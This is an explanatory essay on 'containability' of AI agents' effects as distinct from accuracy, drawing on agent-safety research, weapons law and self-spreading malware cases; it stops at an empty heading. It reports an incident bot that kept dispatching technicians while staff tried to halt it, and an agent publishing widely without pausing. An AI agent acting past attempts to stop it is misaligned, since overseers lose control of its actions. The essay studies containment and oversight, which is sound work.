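# Containability of an AI agent's effects as a requirement separate from accuracy

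## What does it mean to contain an agent's effects, and how does that differ from acting correctly?

The containability of an AI agent is the degree to which people can bound the effects of its actions beforehand and stop or reverse them afterwards. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending emails, editing files or making payments, rather than only producing text. Containability is distinct from behavioural accuracy, which is how often an agent does what its users meant it to do, within the instructions and limits they gave it. An agent may carry out a request exactly and still cause effects that nobody can bound, stop or reverse.

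It remains an open question whether having effects that can't be contained is enough to make an agent unacceptable, however accurate it is. Older fields have faced versions of this question. The law of war prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as that law requires, even if the attacks are well aimed. In computer security, self-spreading programs, including some written to be harmless or helpful, have had effects far beyond what their writers intended. More recently, engineers have begun to build restricted environments and undo functions to limit or reverse the effects of AI agents.

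### What an agent can touch

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent. Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes only systems that operate with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals through at least three tool calls of their own, handle vague instructions across a range of tasks, and have write access to a computer.

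Write access matters most for containability because it lets a system change things outside itself. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself how to proceed. Two agents can run on the same model, follow the same instructions and make the same number of mistakes, yet differ in what those mistakes can affect, because one works on a copy of a spreadsheet and the other on the company's live customer database.

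A user who notices a chatbot's error can discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent sending a message, submitting a form or completing a transaction, where the consequences may persist whatever the agent does next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agent failures can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Both works are concerned with failure, but correct actions can also have lasting effects, since a correct message is as hard to unsend as a mistaken one.

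### Reach, duration and recall

Containability has three parts, and an operator can have one without the others. The first two are limits set in advance on an action's reach (which systems and people it can affect) and its duration (how long it can go on affecting them). Setting either limit is called bounding. The third is recall, which means stopping an effect that is under way and restoring what it changed. Compensation is weaker than recall because it offsets a loss without undoing it. For example, a customer refunded for a mistaken charge may still have gone a week without the money.

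In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed software that executes actions proposed by language models and contains their effects by either reversing them or limiting them in advance. They preferred to undo actions, but some cannot be undone, such as sending an email once a short time has passed. For those, they used what they called damage confinement, for instance by letting an agent read a user's mail but not send any. How much to confine depends on the risk the user will tolerate. In their example, a person might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to let the agent access a bank account.

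A time limit on an agent's permissions can help contain its effects when a stop command fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff were trying to stop it. Each cycle put more people and equipment on the road, and halting the bot did not bring them back. A permission that expired after an hour would have ended the run without anyone's intervention, but it would not have recalled the technicians already sent.

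Restoring the earlier state can also fail even when the stop works perfectly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that people who have read a public message may still know what it said after its author deletes it. They hold that exact restoration requires, among other things, that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can therefore recover a lost file but can't make disclosed information secret again.

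The parts of containment vary independently, so a single "impact" score would blur them. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to risk by altering one feature of a scenario at a time. These features include scale (a message to one recipient or to all employees) and reversibility (a file in the recycle bin or confidential information exposed in public). It also varies whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and how many other people depend on the thing affected (a personal draft or a company-wide template). For example, a confidential letter sent to one wrong address reaches very few people, but the sender can't recall it. A bad edit to the template affects the whole company, but someone can restore a saved copy, at least until a document based on the bad version is sent out.

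"Containability" has no standard definition. Engineers mostly write about blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Other writers use "reversibility" or "damage confinement", and lawyers discuss effects that an attacker can or cannot limit. These terms overlap but differ in emphasis. Blast radius is mainly about how far an agent's effects can extend, while reversibility is mainly about whether they can be undone.

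In computer security, a sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person starting each copy. Its payload is the part that does something other than spread. A worm with a harmless payload, or none, can still reach machines that nobody chose.

### One agent, four cases

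Suppose a shop asks an agent to correct the price of a kettle from £40 to £30. The job might involve editing a private draft of next month's catalogue, or emailing the new price to a million customers.

| | Private draft | Email to a million customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Right price** | Accurate and containable: a colleague can still change the figure. | Accurate and uncontainable: customers learn the correct price and act on it. |
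| **Wrong price** | Inaccurate and containable: someone fixes the draft before anybody relies on it. | Inaccurate and uncontainable: a second email can correct the price, but the first has already had its effect. |

The dispute is over the case where the agent sends the right price to everyone. Nobody is likely to argue about the draft, and there is little to dispute when the wrong price goes to a million people, since greater accuracy and tighter limits would each have helped.

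There is a good case that nothing is wrong with sending the email. The shop wanted the news to spread, the figure was correct, and every working day people make announcements they cannot withdraw. But a correct figure does not limit what follows. Orders may exceed the stock, a rival may cut its own price in reply, and the manager who asked for £30 may have misread the supplier's invoice, in which case the agent has repeated the manager's mistake. The shop can compensate with apologies or vouchers, but it cannot return to the position it was in before the email went out.

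The agent is equally skilled in both columns of the table. The difference is the tool it uses, so you could not tell from a record of how often it gets prices right which column it was working in.

Evaluators disagree about this kind of case. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a task whose instructions moved from internal analysis to mass public distribution. Google's Gemini 3 Flash published the document as instructed, and the study faults it for neither pausing nor warning the user. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) scores damage separately from task failure, and counts only irreversible changes outside the task's scope as damage. A wrong outcome that the agent had authority to produce is only a task failure. Under that rule, an authorised announcement of the right price is neither a failure nor damage.

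The complaint in *AgentAbstain* is about authorisation, and its remedy is to ask the user for confirmation. But a document sent after the user confirms reaches the same audience and is just as hard to withdraw as one sent without asking. An agent that always asked first would satisfy the complaint without being any more containable.

### Risk as likelihood times damage

Engineers usually combine accuracy and containability in a single quantity, risk, which in its simplest form is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this to its own products in May 2026 in *How we contain Claude across products*. The company wrote that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the damage a failure could do, the theoretical blast radius, "only grows as capabilities and access expand". A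 year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of the post such access was routine.

An agent's expected loss can rise even as it fails less often. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, at a cost of £10,000 each time, has an expected loss of £10 a task. If training cuts failures to one in 10,000 but wider access raises the cost of each to £1 million, the expected loss rises to £100 a task. These figures are invented, and Anthropic does not estimate whether the fall in failure rate outweighs the rise in cost per failure.

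Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, split the damage further. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though they write for themselves, and they adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The first factor is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the small chance of a harmful action on each occasion and *T* is the number of occasions. If *h* is 0.1 per cent and *T* is 1,000, the factor is about 63 per cent, so an agent that is very accurate each time can still be more likely than not to do harm over a long run. Severity is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by (1 − ψ), where ψ is the product of detection and remediation. If nothing can remedy the harm, ψ is zero and severity equals the full magnitude, however quickly someone notices. Nagaraj and Lee warn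 that the factors tend to rise together, so multiplying their separate averages would give too low a figure.

These calculations miss the risk from an agent that is accurate but whose effects can't be contained. If risk is the likelihood of failure times damage, an agent that never failed would carry no risk, whatever it had access to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety score with the same problem. The score is one minus the product of the probability of breaking a constraint and the expected severity when that happens, so an agent that breaks no constraint gets a perfect score. The kettle announcement breaks no constraint unless somebody has written one against irrevocable mass mailings.

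Nagaraj and Lee's wording is broader, since a successful action can also be harmful. They argue that how irreversible and far-reaching an agent's action is matters more than how wrong it was. Waghmare and Sufi go furthest, with a classification that applies to a tool call "succeeding as requested" and excludes malfunctions. They ask what someone could restore or compensate for after the call has worked, and they separate this from whether the agent had permission and how serious the consequences are.

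### A separate measure or a separate requirement

Two claims about containability are easily confused. The first is that it needs a separate measure, because accuracy does not reveal it. The second is that it should be a separate requirement, a threshold that an agent must meet however accurate it is. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A car buyer may check both fuel consumption and boot size, yet accept a smaller boot in exchange for lower fuel consumption. Working brakes, however, are a requirement, because no fuel saving makes up for not having them.

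Rabanser and colleagues move from a claim about measurement towards a requirement. They first note that average task success does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. They then leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. This has the form of a requirement, but it applies to how badly an agent fails and does not cover effects that follow from success.

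Anthropic is closer to treating containability as one consideration to weigh against others, and it counts what is lost by not deploying agents among them. Its judgement that the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too high for release in April 2026 looks like a threshold, but it expects to release models of similar capability more broadly as defenders harden critical systems. Government advice leans more towards a threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. It leaves open whether a sufficiently accurate agent could be exempt.

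The strongest result comes from Nagaraj and Lee, who prove that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detection or repair can satisfy a strict limit on the worst outcomes. Only prevention can, for example by removing the dangerous capability from the agent's reach. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and that assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Some reviews can intercept such an action, as when a human approves each payment before it leaves the bank.

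Evidence that accuracy scores miss containability is enough to justify measuring it separately. Making it a separate requirement takes a further argument, which must show why poor containability should rule an agent out, as missing brakes would rule out a car, when other flaws, like a small boot, can be outweighed by strengths.

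## What does the law of war require of a weapon's effects, apart from its aim?

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits how far a weapon's effects may extend as well as what soldiers may aim it at. An attack can be unlawful even if it hits exactly what the attacker intended. The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that most states, but not the United States, have joined. The rule comes close to making containability a separate requirement, but lawyers disagree about how much it demands and whether military need can override it.

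### Three kinds of indiscriminate attack

Article 51(4) of the Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks, which it defines in three limbs. Limb (a) covers attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, such as shelling a town in the hope of hitting a military target. Limb (b) covers methods or means of combat that nobody can direct at such an objective. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a common example, since it could hit London but not a chosen building there. Limb (c) covers methods or means "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

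Limbs (a) and (b) are about aim, while limb (c), the effects limb, is about what a weapon does once used, however well someone aimed it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, published a position paper in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026. The paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, takes limb (c) to include weapons whose effects nobody can control in time or space. To contain an AI agent, an operator would likewise have to limit how long its effects last and how far they reach.

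Under all three limbs of Article 51(4), an attack counts as indiscriminate only if it is consequently liable to strike military objectives and civilians alike. An effect that spread without limit across an uninhabited desert would not meet this condition. The law is concerned with uncontrolled effects because they may reach civilians.

### Well-aimed weapons with unlimited effects

Biological weapons are the standard example of a weapon that can pass limb (b) and fail limb (c). Suppose a shell delivers a contagious disease only to an enemy barracks. The attacker has hit the chosen military objective, but infected soldiers go home on leave and make their families ill, and the attacker cannot stop the disease from spreading. Similarly, if an army poisons a well inside an enemy camp, groundwater may carry the poison to a village that the army never meant to harm.

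A biological weapon's effects can also last a long time even if they don't spread far. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attacker might hope to confine it to a small area. Britain tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, in 1942 and 1943, and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

Fire and floodwater are harder to classify because their effects depend on the place and the weather. A fire that might burn out within an hour on a bare hilltop could reach several towns if it started beside a dry forest.

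These examples show what the effects limb, limb (c), means, but they are poor tests of whether unlimited effects alone can make a weapon unlawful, because other rules already ban both weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons outright, and the ban on poison is older still. A proper test would need a weapon that no special treaty bans.

Limb (c), the effects limb, requires that the attacker be able to keep a weapon's effects within the limits the Protocol sets. The effects need not stop at the target. Nearly every bomb throws fragments beyond what it hits, and IHL accepts some harm to civilians near a military objective.

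### Limits and proportionality

Article 51(5)(b) contains a different rule, proportionality. It prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The greater the anticipated advantage, the more civilian harm the rule allows. Article 51(4)(c) does not mention military advantage. On its wording, a commander who cannot limit a weapon's effects as the Protocol requires may not use the weapon, however great the anticipated advantage.

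An attack can break the rule against excessive civilian harm without breaking the rule against weapons whose effects cannot be limited, or the reverse. An attacker who drops a precise bomb on a lorry beside a crowded hospital can predict and limit its effects, but the harm to civilians may be excessive compared with the military gain from destroying one lorry. A disease released in a barracks may infect no civilians, but the attacker has still used a weapon whose effects nobody could limit.

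The ICRC holds that proportionality requires attackers to count indirect harm wherever and whenever it would occur, if they can reasonably foresee it. But weighing that harm requires an estimate, and for some weapons nobody can make one. The ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to foresee its effects is like firing blind.

Limb (c) is less clear about which limits apply. The phrase "as required by this Protocol" doesn't name the provisions it refers to, and Article 51 sets no maximum radius or duration. If the phrase refers only to proportionality, attackers must be able to keep civilian harm from becoming excessive. Military advantage then becomes relevant again, because a more valuable target raises the threshold for excessive harm.

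Other provisions of the Protocol set limits that do not vary in this way. Articles 35(3) and 55 prohibit methods of warfare that are likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Article 56, with some exceptions, protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations from attacks that could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. If limb (c) also refers to these limits, a weapon whose effects nobody can keep within them is unlawful regardless of the military advantage it would bring.

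On either reading, the requirement on effects is therefore separate from the requirement on aim in one respect: an attacker must be able to limit a weapon's effects, and accurate aim does not provide that ability. The text leaves open whether the limit itself is fixed.

### Unlawful by nature or only in use

Customary international law binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of the customary rules of IHL, drawn from what states do and what they accept as law. Its Rule 11 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Rule 12 defines them in the same three parts as the Protocol, except that part (c) refers to limits required by "international humanitarian law" in general. Rule 71 prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

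Rules 11 and 12 apply to a particular attack, while Rule 71 applies to a weapon wherever anyone uses it. The dispute is over how limited a weapon's lawful uses must be before Rule 71 prohibits it. Under the ICRC's test, an army must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. A more permissive test would prohibit a weapon only if it had no lawful use.

Suppose a rocket typically lands within a kilometre of its aim point. Firing it at a barracks in a city is indiscriminate, but firing it at a column of tanks in an empty desert may be lawful. Under the permissive test, an army could own the rocket, and each launch would be judged separately. Under the ICRC's test, whether the army may own it depends largely on whether it expects to fight in cities. The same question arises for self-spreading code, which might do no damage on one network and a great deal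 on another.

The customary law study lists many weapons that states have described as indiscriminate, including landmines, cluster bombs and Scud missiles, but it found too little consensus to conclude that all of them broke the rule. States have tended to deal with such weapons through specific treaties, some of which set much more exact limits on effects.

### Weapons that must become harmless

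In Hague Convention VIII of 1907, seventy years before Additional Protocol I, states agreed that some weapons must stop being dangerous once they escape control. The convention covered torpedoes and automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept killing Chinese fishermen and sailors after the fighting ended. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on landmines and booby traps, set numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance.

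| Weapon | When it must stop being dangerous |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | Within one hour of the person who laid it losing control of it |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Torpedo (1907) | Once it has missed its target |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (1996) | At least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days |

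None of these limits depends on how well the weapon finds its target, and the rule for torpedoes applies only after a miss. The limits also apply to the weapon's design, so it must become harmless without a stop command. This matters because people may want to stop a weapon when they have lost contact with it.

The 1996 figures depend on two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. As a backup, self-deactivation disables the mine by exhausting an essential part such as a battery. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. The negotiators treated containment as a measurable property with a permitted failure rate, much as engineers treat accuracy.

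Soldiers could still lay anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms if they marked and monitored the area and kept civilians out with fencing or similar means. Armies could therefore limit how long the mines stayed active or how far their effects reached, and did not always have to do both.

Neither kind of limit lets anyone recall the weapon. A mine set to destroy itself on the thirtieth day may still maim someone on the tenth. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states decided that such restrictions did not go far enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to a complete ban in 1997.

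The same agreement also gives some support to the narrow reading of the effects limb. Its definition of the indiscriminate use of mines includes provisions on aim that resemble limbs (a) and (b), but its third provision is the proportionality rule. Its drafters evidently thought that proportionality, together with specific duties such as fencing and self-destruction, could take the place of a general rule on effects.

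The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a better precedent for treating accuracy and containability as separate requirements. The treaty bans cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives called submunitions over an area. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A manufacturer therefore cannot make up for a missing self-destruction mechanism by improving the sensor that finds the target.

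### The nuclear weapons opinion

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, came close to testing whether unlimited effects are enough to make a weapon unlawful. It gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and wrote that their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time". If the law prohibited every weapon whose effects cannot be limited, that finding should have been enough for a complete ban.

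The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such. It also held that using them would generally be contrary to IHL, but that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this second holding, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who voted against it thought the Court should have found nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances.

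One explanation is that the Court never applied limb (c). It found it unnecessary to decide how Additional Protocol I applied to nuclear weapons. The customary principle it stated, that states must never use weapons incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets, is closer to limb (b). Its remark about space and time came in a description of what makes nuclear weapons unusual, and it did not link the remark to a particular legal rule.

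The United Kingdom argued that a low-yield nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The Court observed that no state defending such limited use had shown precisely when it would be justified, but it did not think it had a sufficient basis to conclude that every use would be unlawful.

The Court's reference to a state's survival could be read to mean that a large enough stake might excuse effects that nobody can contain. Containability would then be one consideration to weigh against others, not a requirement. The Court did not say this, and an advisory opinion is not binding. Still, the judges accepted that a weapon's effects could not be contained and did not treat that as settling the matter, which weakens the case for citing the law of war as a clear example of an absolute rule.

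### Reviews before a weapon enters service

States must consider the rules on effects before they use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions, for example for use at sea but not near a town.

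The ICRC argues that reviewers cannot do this unless they can anticipate how the weapon will behave. A high score on a test range would not be enough if nobody could explain what the weapon might do elsewhere. The state must also repeat the review if a modification changes the weapon's function or effects. This requirement is hard to apply to machine-learning systems, because their behaviour may change after the review, or even during an attack.

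Governments conduct these reviews themselves. No outside body has to approve the results, and the Protocol does not require states to publish them. So it is hard to know how often reviewers have rejected a weapon because of its effects, or whether they have ever overlooked those effects because the weapon was accurate. The ICRC considers the reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of the weapons under review.

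### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This includes some old and simple devices, such as mines, as well as systems that use AI. The person who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Armed forces have mostly used these systems against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and with a person supervising.

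The ICRC holds that because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee each strike, the user must judge the lawfulness of every strike that could occur, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user can do this only if the range of possible strikes is limited beforehand. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and to restrict use to situations where no civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time, and where that is impossible the weapon would need to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people.

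Some of these recommendations resemble recall. The ICRC argues that the existing duty to take precautions may already oblige a commander to choose a system that allows rapid deactivation over one that does not, or to choose a non-autonomous weapon instead. It adds that a self-deactivation mechanism is not enough by itself to meet this duty, and that the commander must still take any other feasible step that would spare civilians.

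The ICRC's position is less convincing on swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with one another. The ICRC concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because people can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as a range of probabilities. But gunners can predict where a shell will land only in the same way. The important questions are how wide the range is and how reliable it is, and the ICRC does not specify an acceptable level.

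Autonomous weapons also differ from the disease in the barracks, which spreads after the attack has succeeded. They mainly threaten civilians by striking the wrong target. Much of the concern about their effects is therefore about their aim, and better accuracy would relieve some of it. The proposed limits on time and area are better evidence for a requirement separate from accuracy, because they would apply even to a weapon that usually chose its targets correctly.

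The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics of autonomous weapons have misread the law. In Wood's view, distinction, the duty to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones, is chiefly a rule about how people use weapons. It may restrict where and when a commander can deploy an autonomous weapon, but it cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. Wood accepts that IHL prohibits means of warfare that nobody can use discriminately, but denies that autonomous weapons as a class fit that description. On the broad definition, they include missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades.

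Wood also points out that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they act. An infantryman clearing a trench may see that an enemy soldier is too badly wounded to fight, and must then spare him. A pilot overhead may be unable to see this, but the law does not forbid air attacks for that reason. On this argument, a weapon's limited view of the battlefield does not make the weapon unlawful.

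The two sides disagree most sharply about using a weapon that targets military vehicles in an area where civilian vehicles could also trigger it. The ICRC says that activating such a weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set off strikes. Wood considers anti-tank weapons in an area with heavy construction vehicles and thinks that the attack might be lawful. Destroying the tanks may be critical, no more discriminating weapon may be available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the military gain.

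The ICRC thinks the expected strikes on civilian vehicles rule the attack out, while Wood would weigh them under the proportionality rule. Wood is right that IHL permits attacks that commanders know will harm civilians. But proportionality is about incidental harm, such as injuries to people near a tank when it explodes. A digger that the weapon misidentifies as a tank is itself the target, so it isn't obvious that a rule about incidental harm can excuse mistakes that the commander expected before activating the weapon.

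Wood makes his case for reliable systems, whose errors he says will be fairly predictable. This brings his position closer to that of the ICRC, whose strongest objection is to unpredictable systems. If a commander cannot estimate how often a weapon will strike the wrong vehicle, the weighing Wood describes isn't possible either.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including the mine rules of 1996. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

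The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December, includes a version of the effects limb that would prohibit using these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Limb (c) mentions only limiting, so adding "anticipated" would make foresight an explicit condition, which is close to the ICRC's view. The reference to circumstances ties the prohibition to a particular use, as Wood would prefer, although another paragraph would ban inherently indiscriminate systems in all circumstances.

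The draft also lists ways to control effects, such as limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself. Systems should be capable of timely deactivation, have mechanisms to destroy or neutralise themselves, or both. The GGE on LAWS wrote that states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than the prohibition. It also recommended new legal reviews after modifications that significantly change a system's anticipated effects.

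According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls that report heavily watered down. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he reports that a clear majority at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In the final hours, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a phrase about "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text.

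The conference ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Emma Farge of Reuters (2026) reported that the parties gave themselves two years to develop new rules and left open whether these would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, she wrote, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), took the issue to the UN Security Council three days after the talks ended, arguing that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

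The CCW's parties reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, so Additional Protocol I's rule on weapons' effects already binds the states that joined it, and the customary rules bind other states. In the talks, states have not yet agreed on a limit for autonomous weapons as exact as the 30 and 120 days that the same treaty system set for scattered mines.

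## Is self-spreading code lawful if it damages only its target?

Self-spreading code that damages only its target is probably lawful, according to the best-known expert study of the question and at least one government. Under this view, a state at war may release a program that copies itself onto civilian computers around the world, as long as the copies do no real harm there. This is the closest parallel in the law of war to an AI agent that does exactly what its user asked while its effects spread further than anyone can control. The case for allowing such code depends on treating the spread itself as harmless, which some lawyers and governments are less willing to do.

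### The Tallinn Manual on uncontrolled effects

The expert study is the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), in which about twenty legal scholars and practitioners set out how existing law applies to computer operations. The NATO-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn invited them to do the work, but the opinions are their own and not NATO's. A second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017), replaced the first and renumbered its rules.

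Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (Rule 43 in the first edition) prohibits cyber weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Like Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, it covers both weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. As an example of the second kind, the manual describes malware (harmful software) that an attacker can aim at a particular military network but that will inevitably spread into civilian networks, where it will do harm and the attacker cannot control it. Such malware is unlawful even though it can be aimed accurately.

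The word "harmfully" limits the rule to uncontrolled effects that amount to collateral damage, meaning death or injury to civilians or damage to their property. Effects that are harmless or merely annoying don't count, however far they spread. The experts give the example of "Stuxnet-like malware" that reaches many civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment, which they consider lawful under this rule.

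The harm must also be foreseeable. If an unforeseeable malfunction gives a weapon indiscriminate effects, the attacker has not broken the rule, provided that a proper legal review came first. The experts treat proportionality the same way. Planners must count damage to civilian computers that they expected, or should have expected, the malware to reach, including damage it does on the way to its target. They need not count damage to computers that it reached unforeseeably. But a self-spreading program is built to copy itself, so a state could hardly claim that it did not foresee any spread, though it could plausibly claim that it did not foresee a particular victim.

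The rule is also narrow because it covers only weapons whose effects nobody could limit in any circumstances. Malware that cannot distinguish one computer from another would pass if an attacker could release it inside a closed military network. One lawful use is enough under this permissive test, and Schmitt and the other experts struggled to think of a cyber weapon that would fail it.

The experts' rule on individual attacks prohibits more. They agreed unanimously that an attack is unlawful if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances. Software that disables a certain type of industrial control system might therefore be lawful to use on an isolated military base but unlawful where it would probably disable civilian systems too. When the attacker can foresee and limit the civilian harm, proportionality applies, and most of the experts thought even extensive harm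 could be lawful if the military advantage was great enough.

### A hypothetical case: Scenario 10

*Scenario 10*, one of CCDCOE's hypothetical cases for lawyers to work through, was written by the legal scholar Kubo Mačák. In it, State A develops malware that copies itself from network to network in search of a type of controller that several states use to maintain military equipment. If it finds the controller, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines damage the equipment they are supposed to service. Otherwise, it tries to spread further and then shuts itself down. Tests show that it briefly but significantly slows every computer it enters, and many of those computers will be civilian.

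Mačák sees little difficulty with the malware's aim, because the controllers serve military equipment. The argument against the malware is that its effects on the way to the target do not distinguish civilian from military computers, that it impairs the civilian ones, and that State A does not fully control the extent of these effects.

Self-spreading code that only briefly slows civilian computers is arguably lawful, because inconveniencing a computer's users is not an attack on it. The law prohibits weapons that strike military objectives and civilian objects without distinction, and malware that attacks nothing civilian does not do this, however many civilian computers it passes through. Mačák accepts this reasoning as long as the slowdown stays below the threshold of an attack. If the spread would inevitably cause enough harm to reach that threshold, the malware would be unlawful.

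The result therefore depends on what counts as an attack. IHL defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, but lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer is enough or the damage must be physical. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* describes this dispute and follows the majority of the Tallinn experts in treating an operation as an attack if the victim would have to replace the hardware.

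France sets a lower threshold. Its defence ministry said that an operation is an attack if the targeted equipment can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and someone has to act to restore it (CCDCOE, *National position of France (2019)*). In Scenario 10, a computer that recovers by itself after a few minutes would not meet this threshold. A hospital computer that crashed under the extra load and needed a technician might, although State A could reply that it never targeted the hospital.

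Mačák adds that State A should assess any safeguards in the malware, such as a kill switch that stops it from spreading further. An effective kill switch would let State A limit the effects if the malware behaved unexpectedly, which strengthens the case that the malware is not indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC recommended kill switches for military cyber tools in 2021. However, a kill switch is only a partial recall, because it stops further spread without repairing the damage already done. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time and on the command reaching every copy.

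Scenario 10 raises another problem that Mačák's analysis does not cover. The malware recognises a type of controller, not whether an enemy owns it. Several states use that controller, and some of them may be neutral. If the malware reached a neutral country, it would work as designed and destroy that country's equipment. France holds that states at war must not cause harmful effects to digital infrastructure on neutral territory.

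### Stuxnet and NotPetya

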